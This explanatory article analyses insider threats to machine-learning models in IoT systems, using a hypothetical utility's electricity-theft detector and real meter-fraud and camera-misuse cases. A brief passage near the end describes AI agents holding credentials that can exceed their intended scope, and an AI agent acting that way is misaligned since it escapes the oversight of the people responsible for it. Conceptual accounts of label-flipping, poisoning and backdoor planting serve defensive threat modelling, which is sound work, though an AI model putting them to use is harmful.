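# Insider attacks on machine learning in the Internet of Things: how privileged access changes the attacker model

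## What an insider is, and how IoT systems come to depend on learned models

In an insider attack on machine learning, someone who already has legitimate access to part of the system around a learned model tries to make the model fail or to extract private information from it. The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of physical devices with sensors or controls, such as electricity meters, factory sensors and hospital monitors, that send data over a network and often act on the result. Their operators use learned models to find intrusions, faults and fraud in that data. These systems give many people insider access. Staff label the data, engineers write the training code, contractors repair the devices and customers live with them, and each can change something the model depends on.

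Security analysis of such a system starts from an attacker model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, gave researchers much of the vocabulary for attacks on learned models, but they assumed an outsider, someone with no granted access who must break in or use only what is open to the public. They named insiders as a subject for future work. Aloraini, Javed and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial machine learning in IoT from an insider point of view*, reviewed attacks on IoT models from the insider's side and described their survey as the first to join the two subjects.

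### From a meter reading to a physical action

A hypothetical electricity company with 200,000 smart meters wants to find customers who steal power by bypassing or rigging their meters. Real utilities have long had this problem. *Evaluating Electricity Theft Detectors in Smart Grid Networks* (Mashima and Cárdenas, 2012) reports that electricity theft was estimated to cost billions of dollars a year in many countries, and describes utilities that already searched smart-meter data for abnormal consumption.

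Engineers commonly divide an IoT system into four layers, although Aloraini and colleagues note that this division is not universally agreed. An electricity meter reading, for example, passes through all four. In the sensing layer, often called the perception layer, the meter measures a household's electricity use. In the arrangement that the University of Illinois describes, the network layer carries the reading over a field-area network, sometimes through neighbouring meters, to a meter data management service. That service belongs to the middleware layer, where servers store the readings and the model usually runs. The model compares the household's consumption with patterns from past cases and returns a score. In the application layer, a member of staff sees the address on a list of suspected thefts and sends an inspector. A utility can also control an advanced meter remotely, so a command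 may travel the same route in reverse, for instance to cut off the supply.

No step in this chain checks the number against the household until the inspector arrives. A false number that enters at the meter looks the same in the middleware as a true one.

Operators depend on learned models largely because of the volume of data. At one reading every half hour, 200,000 meters produce 9.6 million readings a day, and theft has no single signature that a programmer could write as a rule. Researchers have tried many kinds of classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. *EnThM* (2026) lists support vector machines, several sorts of neural network and a genetic-programming method, along with one design that builds in the experience of field inspectors. Operators rely on similar models in intrusion detection systems, which monitor network traffic and raise an alarm when it looks like an attack.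 The dependence deepens with daily use, because once inspectors visit only the addresses that the model flags, nobody discovers that it wrongly gave a household a low score.

### Training, use and the basic attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference taxonomy of attacks on learned models published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes a training stage from a deployment stage. During training, an algorithm receives examples with known answers, called labels, and adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. For the utility, an example is a record of one meter's consumption, and its label is either "theft" or "honest". In deployment, the finished model predicts labels for new records. The utility repeats the training every month, so false data recorded in March can affect the model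 trained in April.

Most learning methods assume that training data and later inputs follow the same distribution, and that neither comes from an attacker. Aloraini and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of learned models to these assumptions.

Poisoning means changing training data, or the updates that devices send during training, so that the model learns something wrong. For example, a technician who makes a few hundred meters under-report teaches the model that unusually low consumption is normal. In federated learning, devices keep their data and send only model updates to a central server. One dishonest device can poison the shared model without touching anyone else's records. Label flipping is poisoning that changes only the recorded answer, as when an inspector finds a bypassed meter and records the household as honest. Clean-label attacks alter the examples and leave the labels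 unchanged. *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes them as an emerging threat, because they get past the standard checks on training data.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. An engineer could plant one that makes the model clear any household whose consumption dips in a particular way at a particular hour. The model performs as before on all other households, so an ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs, though an attacker can also plant one through the source code. In a utility, an engineer might control the training data and a customer the later inputs.

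An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output, without changing the model itself. For example, a customer might steal a little power every day instead of a lot at once to avoid detection.

Privacy attacks use a model's answers to extract information about people or about the model itself. An analyst allowed to query the theft model might work out whether a particular household's records were in the training set. Many insiders can get such information more directly. *Differential Privacy for Secure Machine Learning in Healthcare IoT-Cloud Systems* (2025) points out that authorised users may have access to the raw records before any privacy protection is applied.

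### The dimensions of an attack

Huang and colleagues describe learning under attack as a game. The defender picks a learning algorithm *H*. The attacker picks two procedures, *A*(train) to corrupt the training data and *A*(eval) to corrupt the data the model will later work on. The defender applies *H* to the corrupted training set to get a model *f*. An evaluation then compares the prediction *f*(*x*) with the true answer *y* for each point in the later data.

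An attack's influence determines which moves the attacker has. A causative attack uses *A*(train), with or without *A*(eval). An exploratory attack cannot alter training, so the attacker alters later inputs or probes the trained model for information. Huang and colleagues classify attacks by influence and by two properties that describe the attacker's aim, specificity and the kind of security violation. They discuss the attacker's knowledge separately. Later writers, including Aloraini and colleagues, usually list knowledge as a fourth dimension and call the security violation the goal.

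| Dimension | Possible values | In the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Causative or exploratory | An inspector's false labels; a customer's disguised theft |
| Specificity | A range from targeted to indiscriminate | Shielding one household; making the model miss thefts everywhere |
| Goal | Integrity, availability or privacy | Thieves pass as honest; errors are so common that staff abandon the model; household data leaks |
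| Knowledge | White-box (full), grey-box (partial) or black-box (none) | An engineer; an inspector who knows the labels; most customers |

An experiment by Huang and colleagues illustrates these terms. They studied a detector for denial-of-service attacks, which are floods of hostile traffic, on a backbone network. The attacker added traffic during training so that the detector would later miss a flood along one route. This attack is causative and targeted, and its goal is to compromise integrity. The attacker had partial knowledge, since it could see traffic only at the point of entry. Raising average traffic by 10% increased the share of floods that the detector missed from 3.67% to 28%. IoT researchers still use these terms. For instance, *Online AutoML* (2026) divides poisoning of network models into availability and integrity attacks.

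The scheme fits insiders imperfectly because it defines a causative attack by influence over the training data, which does not clearly cover an engineer who edits the training code or swaps one finished model for another. Vassilev and colleagues fill that gap by listing control of the source code and control of the model as separate capabilities. Huang and colleagues also assume that an outsider can usually create only malicious examples, as a spammer writes spam, whereas an insider may be able to alter benign ones too. For example, a thief can distort the record of one house, but an inspector can also mark honest households as thieves.

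Insiders also differ in what they know about the model. Aloraini and colleagues assume that an insider has full or partial knowledge of it. This assumption fits the engineers, but a technician may know nothing about the model and still control readings from thousands of meters. Huang and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, because secrets leak, but they warn that assuming an all-knowing attacker can make the analysis too pessimistic. A defender can estimate what an insider knows, rather than guess, because the employer can look up what each job requires a person to know.

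### Who counts as an insider

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) broadly defines an insider in *Defining Insider Threats* as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. For attacks on IoT models, a more useful definition is any person, organisation, device or software account that misuses legitimate access. This definition includes machines, which CISA's does not, and excludes people who only have knowledge of an organisation's resources.

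The familiar insider is the malicious employee, who acts on purpose out of greed or a grievance. A careless employee does damage without meaning to. CISA separates negligence, where people know the rules and ignore them, from accident. An inspector who fills in labels without visiting the houses corrupts the training data, as does one who takes bribes. The careless inspector's errors are likely to be scattered, while the bribed inspector's errors protect whoever paid.

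An outsider who steals credentials is still an outsider, because nobody granted them access. However, the thief has the same permissions as the employee whose account they use. Limits on what an account can change therefore help against both thieves and malicious employees, while background checks on staff help only against the employees.

Contractors and suppliers have access under an agreement, and their own employers supervise them. CISA treats them as a separate third-party threat. A supplier whose software updates go to every device may have more reach than any employee.

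The last kind of insider is the device owner who profits from false readings. CISA's examples do not mention customers, but Aloraini and colleagues treat such an owner as an insider. In their example, a regulator installs sensors around factories and trains a model on the emissions data. A polluting factory tampers with the readings from its own site, which it can do without an account on the regulator's servers. These kinds also combine, and CISA has a category for insiders who collude with someone outside.

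Whether software counts as an insider is disputed. CISA revised its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* in September 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that the new material on AI covers only its use to manipulate or deceive people. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), executives of security companies objected that machine accounts and AI agents with standing permissions are insiders too. These executives sell products for the problem they describe, but their point is hard to dismiss for an IoT system, where the account that moves meter readings into the training set normally belongs to a program.

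Researchers use "insider" more loosely than these definitions allow. Some of the studies that Aloraini and colleagues review count as insider attacks because the attacker has complete knowledge of the model, whatever the attacker's job or access. In one study of a smart home, the attacker has obtained the password for the central access point and may already know the victim. This attacker is closer to an outsider with stolen credentials. Such results are good evidence of what an attacker's knowledge makes possible, but weaker evidence of what a particular employee could do.

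### Why connected devices blur the boundary

An office has a fairly clear boundary between people who have badges and accounts and people who don't. *Smart Insiders* (Nurse, Erola and colleagues, 2016) was early to argue that connected devices blur this boundary. The paper covers the watches, phones and other personal devices that employees bring to work, and does not discuss attacks on learned models. But it also remarks, more broadly, that in some sense "all devices can be 'insiders'", because the old perimeter has become so vague that anything might have authorised access.

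A smart meter fits that remark better than a watch does. The utility depends on the meter's readings but seldom sees the meter, which spends years in a customer's hallway. Many IoT devices also have too little processing power and memory for strong protection, and Nurse and colleagues list physical tampering among the results. Other people have access through their work. A manufacturer may write the meter's software, an installer may fit the meter, a telecoms company may carry its data and a technician may open it for repairs, all with permission. Enlit World's *Combatting fraud and theft in the smart grid* lists the local technician who helps consumers rig their meters as one type of thief. In that case, the technician has official access to the meter and the consumer has access because it is in their home.

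Organisations can restrict and monitor insiders. *Differential Privacy for Secure Machine Learning in Healthcare IoT-Cloud Systems* names activity logs and role-based access control, which gives each account only the permissions its job needs. Both work best on servers, and neither records when a customer physically tampers with a meter unless the meter can detect it.

### The people at the utility

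The hypothetical utility trains its theft-detection model on 1,000,000 labelled records, of which 20,000 (2%) are thefts. Four groups of people have routine access to some part of the system.

| Group | Number | Legitimate access | Reach of one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 10 | Decide the labels on training records | 100,000 records, about 2,000 of them thefts if thefts are evenly spread |
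| Technicians | 50 | Service the meters | 4,000 meters, or 2% of the total |
| Engineers | 4 | Change the training code and release models | The model's verdict on every household |
| Customers | One per meter | Live with the device | One meter |

The rarity of theft affects how much influence each person's access gives them. A model that classified every household as honest would be right on 98% of the records but would never find a thief. The model learns what theft looks like from the other 2%, and each inspector is responsible for about a tenth of those.

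## Listing who can reach the data, the model and the devices

The utility's inspectors, technicians, engineers and customers all have some access, but a defender can't tell from their job titles which attacks they could carry out. The first step is therefore to list what people in each role can read and change, what they know about the model, and which of its outputs they can see.

A general list of actors is a poor substitute for a list of the people who have access to a particular system. *Unraveling Attacks in Machine Learning-based IoT Ecosystems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides the people around a model into data owners, model owners, model consumers and adversaries. Its adversary resembles an ordinary consumer, who uses the model through its interface and may get the model itself if its owner permits. An inspector whose job is to label records doesn't fit any of these categories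 well.

### Five powers

Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, objected that many researchers gave their attackers unrealistic abilities, such as complete knowledge of the detector or unlimited attempts to fool it. They proposed to describe an attacker by the power they have over five elements of the system:

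- Training data: the attacker can read it, write to it or do neither. Writing includes adding records and altering existing ones, labels included.
- Feature set: the attacker has full, partial or no knowledge of the features, which are the quantities that a program calculates from raw data for the model to work on. One of the utility's features might be a household's average consumption at night.
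- Detection model: the attacker has full, partial or no knowledge of the trained model, including its settings and where it draws the line between classes.
- Oracle: the attacker can submit inputs and observe the model's outputs. This feedback can be unlimited, limited or absent.
- Manipulation depth: the attacker changes either the raw data, called the problem space, or the calculated features, called the feature space.

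A person can have one of these powers without the others. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that being able to write to the training data does not mean knowing the features. Even someone who can read the data may not know them, because an organisation can store raw data and calculate the features just before training. At the utility, an inspector could spend years labelling records from charts of half-hourly readings without learning what the model calculates from those readings.

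Manipulation depth matters because changing a feature is easy in theory but hard in practice. Suppose a detector uses the duration of a network connection. An attacker working in the feature space enters a larger number, while one working in the problem space has to rewrite the malicious program so that it pauses and the connection lasts longer. In a real system, only someone who controls the component that turns raw data into features can change a feature directly. A technician who recalibrates a meter works in the problem space, whereas an engineer who controls that component can alter the calculated night-time average itself.

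Apruzzese and colleagues also ranked the powers by how easily an attacker could obtain them. They assumed the attacker already controlled at least one device on the network. In the most realistic attack, the attacker changes raw traffic with partial knowledge of the features, no feedback and no access to the training data. They considered access to the training data or the model unrealistic in most cases, since organisations keep both on well-protected machines. An attacker would have to break into the vendor to reach either one for a commercial product.

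Much of this ranking reverses for insiders. Inspectors write to the training data as part of their job, and engineers know the model because they built it. Insiders can also get feedback on the model's output more easily. An intrusion detection system normally sends its alerts only to administrators, so an intruder has to guess the output from how the defenders react. Similarly, the utility's customers learn something about the output only when an inspector visits. But the inspector receives some of the output directly, as a list of addresses to visit.

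Periodic retraining gives some people indirect write access to the training data. An intruder can generate traffic and hope that the operator later trains on it. Apruzzese and colleagues consider this infeasible without read access, because the intruder cannot check whether the samples entered the training set. A technician who alters meters has the same uncertainty, but can try again because the utility retrains every month and allows the technician to return.

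### From layers to powers

Aloraini and colleagues adopted the five powers and added a procedure for finding out which insiders have them. An analyst takes the layers of the IoT system one at a time and asks whether the layer lies inside the organisation's boundary. If so, the analyst asks whether it interacts with the learned model. A layer that fails either test drops out of the analysis. For each remaining layer, the analyst asks:

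- What power could an insider have here?
- What goal could they achieve?
- Which attacks does their power allow?
- Which layer would they use as an entry point?
- Could the attack be targeted, indiscriminate or both?
- What would a successful attack do to the model?

Some answers follow from others. Power to write to the training data, for example, makes a causative attack possible.

The survey's first case is the Chatty Factory, a British research project. Its products contain sensors that report how customers use them, to help the manufacturer improve the design. People and software then annotate this data. Aloraini and colleagues describe a human annotator as having write access, full knowledge of the features, no knowledge of the model and no feedback. Annotators handle both raw and processed data, so they can change either. An annotator with a competing interest could mislabel the data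 so that the factory redesigns its products around preferences its customers don't have.

The staff who train the model in the next stage also have write access. They know the features and the model in full, which allows more sophisticated poisoning. They usually see only processed data, so the survey limits their attacks to the feature space. It again lists them as getting no feedback from the model, which is hard to accept, since anyone who trains a model can run it on any input and read the result.

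This list excludes the other three stages because the sensors are in customers' hands, outside the factory, and the survey finds that neither the design stage nor the manufacturing stage interacts with the model. But designers read the model's findings, which gives them feedback that an annotator lacks, so a designer and an annotator could work together on an attack.

The second case is a facial recognition system that controls access to a building or service. A camera captures the image, a pre-processing module extracts features, and an identification module compares them with stored examples. An insider who knows how the system works and has a colleague's photograph could present a fabricated image to the camera and pass as the colleague. In the survey, this insider has read access, full or partial knowledge of the features and the model, and no feedback.

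It finds no realistic attack on the pre-processing module, on the grounds that the module only connects the other two. The analysis by Apruzzese and colleagues suggests otherwise, because an attacker must control this module to alter features directly. A programmer who maintains it therefore has more power than anyone standing in front of the camera.

The insider at the identification module is an ordinary employee. The organisation asks its staff for ID photos to train the system, so any of them can add to the training data. Aloraini and colleagues assume this employee knows nothing about the features or the model, but still conclude that a poisoned photo could plant a backdoor. They class the photo as a feature-space change, although a photo is raw data and belongs in the problem space.

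### Access without knowledge

The employee with the ID photo contradicts the survey's threat model, which assumes that every insider has white-box or grey-box knowledge. This employee knows neither the features nor the model, and so is a black-box attacker unless knowing one's own photograph counts as partial knowledge. The factory's annotator is a less clear exception, because knowing everything about the features but nothing about the model still counts as grey-box under the survey's definition.

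The assumption also affected which papers the survey included, because a white-box setting was one of its selection criteria. For example, it includes Pierazzi and colleagues' attack on an Android malware detector because the attacker has perfect knowledge, which "can be an insider scenario". The survey doesn't describe any employee or job that would provide this knowledge.

Researchers often assume that an attacker has complete knowledge for a different purpose, to test a system against the worst case. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, published by the US standards institute NIST (2025), gives this as the main reason to analyse such "white-box" attacks. A successful white-box attack therefore gives a defender a limit to plan for.

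Selecting attacks by how much the attacker knows may also have biased the survey's conclusions about which attacks matter. Four of the five applications it tabulates involve attacks on a finished model, and only one involves poisoned training data. Aloraini and colleagues conclude that insiders have a greater variety of methods after training. However, many of those methods use the model's parameters to calculate a small change to an input, so they require the complete knowledge that the survey selected for, whereas an inspector can flip a training label without any knowledge of the model.

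Asking whether someone is inside the organisation's boundary causes a different error, because it excludes people who have legitimate access. In the Chatty Factory, it excludes the customers who own the products and any supplier who maintains the sensors. The survey does not apply the rule consistently either. It treats the polluting factory as an insider because the regulator's sensors stand around that factory, which is outside the regulator's premises. Applied strictly to the utility, the rule would exclude all 200,000 meters. Kammüller, Nurse and Probst, in *Attack Tree Analysis for Insider Threats on the IoT using Isabelle*, warn that the IoT gives insiders "unexpected access possibilities and information flow", and the rule excludes the places where such access is likely. An analyst can fix the procedure by asking who has permission to touch a layer, wherever that layer is.

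### Power over the code and the model

None of the five powers covers an engineer who edits the training code or replaces the finished model. Apruzzese and colleagues deliberately left out direct changes to the detector, reasoning that an attacker who controls it has already won and has simpler ways to reach their goals than a subtle attack on the model. That reasoning makes sense for an intruder, but an engineer at the utility has such control from the first day on the job. The engineer may prefer a subtle change to open sabotage, because they keep their job and the altered model stays in use.

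NIST covers such changes in its list of six capabilities, which compares with the five powers as follows:

| What the person can do | Among the five powers | Among the six capabilities | Example at the utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the training data | Training data (read) | None; counts as knowledge | Engineer |
| Add or alter training records | Training data (write) | Training data control | Technician |
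| Choose the labels | Training data (write) | Label limit, which states whether the attacker can | Inspector |
| Change the training code | None | Source code control | Engineer |
| Change the model's parameters | None | Model control | Engineer |
| Submit inputs and see the outputs | Oracle | Query access | Engineer |
| Alter inputs to the finished model | Manipulation depth | Testing data control | Customer |

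The inspector and the technician can both write to the training data, so the five powers alone don't distinguish them. The label limit does, because the inspector can change only the labels and the technician only the readings. The technician is therefore restricted to clean-label poisoning.

Someone without access to a server can also have model control, because NIST's definition includes sending malicious updates in federated learning. If the utility trained its model that way, anyone able to tamper with a meter's software would have a small amount of control over the model.

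NIST treats knowledge as a separate dimension instead of inferring it from a person's status, as the survey mistakenly does. It also notes that read access can be crucial even to someone who can't change anything, because it makes stronger white-box attacks possible. Its grey-box category is broad enough to include both an attacker who knows the model's architecture but not its parameters and one who knows the whole model but not the training data. A defender should therefore write down what each role knows instead of the word "grey-box". The five powers are still useful for describing manipulation depth, which none of the six capabilities covers.

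### An insider who can do almost everything

*Differential Privacy for Secure Machine Learning in Healthcare IoT-Cloud Systems* (December 2025) defines three classes of attacker, each with all the capabilities of the one before. A passive attacker follows the rules but tries to infer private information from what they can see. An active attacker can also alter, insert or delete data in transit, take over the local computers that process readings from many devices, and collude with others. An insider also has valid credentials, detailed knowledge of the system and the ability to bypass some security controls.

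An insider with every kind of access is a useful worst case for designing a hospital's defences, but almost no staff member has that much access. A nurse with a valid login usually cannot rewrite network traffic, and neither can a utility inspector. If defenders listed every role as having full access, they could no longer use the list to decide whose access to restrict first.

However, the paper also records the limits on its insider, which neither the five powers nor the survey's questions require. These include activity logs, role-based access control, and signed audit trails that make it hard to forge an entry or deny an action. The limits belong next to the powers in the list, with the names of the people who can switch them off. Permission to edit the logs is also a power worth listing, because the paper's insider may try to delete or modify them to hide earlier actions.

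The paper also notes that patients or healthcare providers control the devices, outside companies may run the local computers, and external providers run the cloud servers. Researchers, drug companies and insurers may also be able to use those servers. A list of only the hospital's staff would omit most of these parties.

### Programs that hold credentials

A service account is an account that a program uses to do its work. At the utility, a program uses one to copy readings from the meter data management service into the training set. This account can write every reading that the model learns from, so anyone who can edit the program or obtain the account's password can do the same.

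AI agents complicate the list because they choose their own steps towards a task, which makes their behaviour less predictable than that of a program that copies data. CISA's guidance on insiders does not cover them.

Guidance on AI agents comes much closer to treating them as insiders. Cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which lists privilege first among the risks from agents. In its notice of the guidance, CISA advises organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The US National Security Agency (NSA) highlights the guidance's call for explicit accountability and human oversight. *When Software Starts Acting on Its Own*, a commentary on the guidance, says outright that a compromised agent can function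 as an insider threat.

*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reported in October that NIST, CISA and NSA had set out ten voluntary practices for responding to AI agents that cause harm. So the agencies recommend for agents much of what they recommend for trusted staff, even though CISA's definition of an insider excludes agents.

Permissions matter more than labels in deciding what belongs on the list. A coding agent working under an engineer's login can change the training code and release a model, so it needs its own entry that records those permissions and names the person responsible for it. The entry is needed even if nobody intends any misuse, because a poorly governed agent can exceed its intended scope on its own, as a security adviser quoted by SecureWorld pointed out.

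### The utility's list

Asking who has access to each layer adds three entries to the utility's original list of four groups: the company that supplies the meters and their software, the service account that copies the readings, and the office staff who send inspectors to suspected thefts. The office staff cannot edit records, but they decide which houses an inspector visits, and a house can only be labelled "theft" after a visit.

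| Role | Can read | Can write | Knowledge of the model | Feedback | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | Records assigned to them | Labels | Perhaps some features | Addresses they are sent to | 100,000 records, about 2,000 of them thefts |
| Technician | Readings of the meters they service | Raw readings | None | None | 4,000 meters, or 2% |
| Engineer | All training data | Features, training code and released models | Full | Unlimited | All 200,000 households |
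| Customer | Their own readings | Raw readings of their own meter | None | An inspector's visit | One meter |
| Office staff | List of suspected thefts | Nothing directly; they choose which houses to inspect | None | All flagged addresses | Every flagged household |
| Meter supplier | Depends on the contract | Raw readings, through software updates | None | None | Up to 200,000 meters |
| Copying account | All readings | All readings sent for training | None | None | Readings from 200,000 meters |

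The customer and the supplier have the same kind of power, but their reach differs by a factor of up to 200,000. Only the engineers have full knowledge, but five of the other six roles can alter readings or labels without it.

An analyst can fill in such a table correctly and still miss people, often because of forgotten accounts. An engineer who left last year belongs in the table until someone closes their account. Service accounts, which programs use, are easier to forget because no resignation prompts anyone to close them. People who change jobs inside the company cause a similar problem when they keep their old permissions. A technician who becomes an inspector, for example, can alter a reading and then choose its label, although no single row in the table allows both.

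When people share a password, the reach column understates what each of them can change. If the ten inspectors use one login, each can change all 1,000,000 labels instead of 100,000, and the log doesn't show which inspector made a change.

An analyst who starts from the staff directory misses the suppliers, because their names are in the purchasing department's contracts. The utility therefore has to compare its table with those contracts and ask each supplier which of its employees can send an update to the meters.

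## Judging what an insider wants and how likely an attack is

The utility's table shows what each person could do to the theft model, but most of them will never try. To decide whose access to restrict first, the utility also has to judge what each person might gain from an attack and what they would risk.

### What insiders want

Outsiders often don't care which organisation they attack. For example, a criminal who spreads malicious software wants it to get past the intrusion detection system of any company it reaches. An insider is more likely to want something from one organisation, perhaps a single decision. A bribed inspector wants the utility to clear one house of suspicion, the one belonging to the person who paid. The inspector has no reason to make the model less accurate for other houses, because a model that works well attracts less attention.

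| Goal | Likely attack | Example at the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Money from a specific wrong decision | Targeted attack on integrity, through false labels, altered readings or a backdoor | An inspector records a paying thief as honest |
| Revenge for a grievance | Indiscriminate attack on availability, for instance by causing false alarms | An engineer ruins the model before resigning |
| Advantage for a competitor | Copying the model, or slowly making it less accurate | An engineer gives the model to a rival software company |
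| Curiosity about private data | Reading the data directly | A technician checks when a neighbour is at home |
| Safety from someone who is threatening them | Whatever that person demands | A gang forces an inspector to clear its buildings |

Money is easy to document as a motive because it leads to prosecutions and financial losses. The South African power company Eskom disclosed in December 2024 that criminals had generated illegal tokens for prepaid electricity. Mawson (2025) reported in *Eskom makes gains in containing electricity breach* that Eskom blamed the breach partly on staff who colluded with the criminals.

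The table's examples of revenge, competition and coercion are hypothetical. However, *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) lists corporate competitors and insiders among those who could poison training data, and warns that spies inside a foreign laboratory or contractor could do it too. Coercion is especially hard to predict from an employee's circumstances. An inspector with no debts and no complaints about the job might still clear a house if someone threatened their family.

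### Why insiders favour small changes

An outsider in another country may lose nothing when an attack fails, and can try again. An inspector works under their own name, and the utility knows which houses they visited. An inspector who wants to keep their job therefore has to make false labels look like ordinary mistakes.

Suppose an inspector clears 20 guilty households in a year. The utility's 1,000,000 training records cover 200,000 meters, an average of five each, so the inspector has to falsify about 100 labels, or 0.1% of the 100,000 they are responsible for. If a colleague finds one of the thefts, the inspector can say the customer hid it well.

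Other insiders also have excuses. A technician can blame a faulty meter, an engineer can call a harmful change to the training code a bug, and a customer can say that the house was empty for a month. These excuses become less believable with repetition, which favours targeted attacks over indiscriminate ones. An insider who has already decided to leave needs an excuse less, and may prefer a large change that causes obvious damage.

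### Rigged meters in Puerto Rico, Malta and Brazil

In 2009 an electric utility in Puerto Rico asked the FBI to help investigate widespread theft that it linked to its smart meters. The FBI sent an alert to selected companies and law enforcement agencies in May 2010. The case became public almost two years later, when the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2012) obtained the alert.

The FBI, citing confidential sources, said it believed that utility employees and former employees of the meter manufacturer were altering meters for cash and training others to do the same. They charged $300 to $1,000 for a residential meter and about $3,000 for a commercial one. They changed the settings through a port that technicians use to diagnose faults, which left the meter physically intact. Some customers used a cruder method, disabling their own meters at night and restoring them during working hours,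 when a technician might visit.

These changes typically reduced a bill by 50% to 75%. The meter still reported some consumption, so it appeared to work normally. In a spot check, the utility found alterations in about 10% of meters. The FBI estimated that the losses could reach $400 million a year.

The FBI did not name the utility, but KrebsOnSecurity noted that only the Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority did nearly that much business on the island. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Smart Meter Hacks* (2012) put the authority's total income at about $4.5 billion and doubted the FBI's estimate. If 10% of customers with average bills paid 50% to 75% too little, a utility with that income would lose roughly $240 million to $365 million a year. The FBI's figure is possible if heavy users, who had the most to gain, were more likely to buy an altered meter. It is too high if the utility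 concentrated its spot check on suspicious meters.

The FBI predicted with "medium confidence" that this type of fraud would spread as more utilities installed smart meters. That rating did not cover the identity of the culprits.

A case in Malta provides firmer evidence against insiders, because several of them pleaded guilty. In February 2014 the energy minister announced that staff of the national utility, Enemalta, appeared to have rigged smart meters to record too little consumption. According to The Malta Independent's *Government busts smart meter tampering racket* (2014), the meters' Italian inspectors at first found nothing wrong with them. MaltaToday's *Enemalta customers paid up to €5,200 for tampered smart meters* reports that some customers had complained about high bills before middlemen offered them a "solution". Customers testified that they had paid between €500 and €5,200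 for a rigged meter.

Investigators in southern Brazil had a harder time proving that anyone had tampered with the meters. Over two months, recorded consumption fell at about ten medium-sized factories in one region. Some factories in the area ran their own generators when electricity was expensive, which could explain periods without any current. But the utility was delivering more power to the region than its meters recorded, and its staff found no fault when they checked the power lines.

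Two months later, a routine remote check of one factory's meter showed a combination of current and voltage that was very unlikely in normal use. A laboratory then found remote-controlled electronics hidden inside a component that maintenance staff use to disconnect the meter, although the seals looked untouched. The thieves had made a wiring mistake in this one device, and without it the investigators might never have looked inside. Police and the utility later found four more suspicious devices. Investigators estimated that the thefts caused about $1 million in losses in less than a year.

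The Brazilian case is weaker evidence about employees because investigators did not establish that utility staff took part. But a factory that profits from false readings on its own premises is an insider in the same sense as the polluting factory in the survey by Aloraini and colleagues.

### What rigged meters would teach a theft model

The people involved in the Puerto Rican, Brazilian and Maltese frauds wanted money or lower bills; they were not attacking a learned model. Their false readings could still poison any theft detector that a utility later trained on them, because the utility would record undiscovered thieves as honest.

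Suppose 10% of the example utility's meters were altered, the share found in Puerto Rico's spot check. At five records per meter, its 20,000 altered meters would contribute 100,000 records of theft labeled "honest". The training set contains only 20,000 records labeled "theft". If the two groups look alike, only one in six of these records is labeled "theft". A model that predicts the more common label would classify all of these households as honest, including those that inspectors had correctly identified as thieves.

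An accuracy test that used the same labels would not reveal the problem, since the model would still agree with 98% of them.

Smaller frauds would do much less harm. If insiders altered 1,000 meters, they would add 5,000 mislabelled records, and 80% of the records with this pattern would still be labelled correctly. If they altered 4,000 meters, the number that one technician services, there would be as many mislabelled records as correct ones. One technician would take an enormous risk by altering all 4,000, but several technicians could reach that total together.

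This calculation is simplified, because a real model can use other features to tell the groups apart. For instance, a meter altered during the period its records cover may show a sudden drop in consumption. If a technician alters the meter before that period, the records contain no such drop, and the household just appears to use little electricity.

### Employees who spied through cameras

Employees curious about other people's lives can often look directly at a model's training data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the home camera company Ring over such access. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) alleged that before September 2017 every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could view and download every customer's videos. Some of them had a business reason to watch, such as labelling people and objects to train algorithms.

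The FTC alleged that between June and August 2017 one employee watched thousands of recordings from at least 81 female users. He looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". A colleague reported him, but her supervisor replied that it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor escalated the report only after noticing that the man was watching only "pretty girls". In January 2018 another employee used a colleague's email address to find her camera and watch her recordings.

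According to the FTC, Ring learned of these incidents from employee reports, not technical monitoring, and had no way to know how many others had occurred. The Record reported that Ring settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's proposed order required Ring to pay $5.8 million and delete the models and algorithms it had derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed. A company can therefore lose a model because of how its staff handled the training data, even if nobody tampered with the model.

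More recent cases involve police officers and Flock cameras, a network of connected cameras that read car number plates. Gioino (2026) reported in *An Ohio police lieutenant allegedly used Flock cameras 29 times to track* that a grand jury had indicted a lieutenant in October. Prosecutors said he had used the cameras 29 times over 16 months to search for someone he knew, for personal reasons. He came forward during an audit by his department. In September, prosecutors in Indiana charged five officers with similar misuse, and accused one of looking up his ex-wife's car more than 950 times in six months. Flock said in August that it logs every search, but logging does little to stop misuse if nobody reads the logs.

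Employees can also see private footage without misusing their access. Meta has acknowledged that contractors may review what users of its smart glasses share with its AI, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments*. This kind of work makes misuse harder to recognise, because a reviewer may open the same video out of curiosity or as part of the job.

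### How often insiders attack

General figures on insiders come mainly from studies of data breaches and workplace fraud. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* attributes 3% of breaches to deliberate misuse of legitimate access, compared with 7% in the 2025 edition and 8% in 2024. SpyCloud, a security company, puts the sample at more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, so 3% is about 660 cases. It also notes that insiders had some part in 12% of the breaches. Much of the difference between 3% and 12% is probably due to mistakes, which Verizon counts separately.

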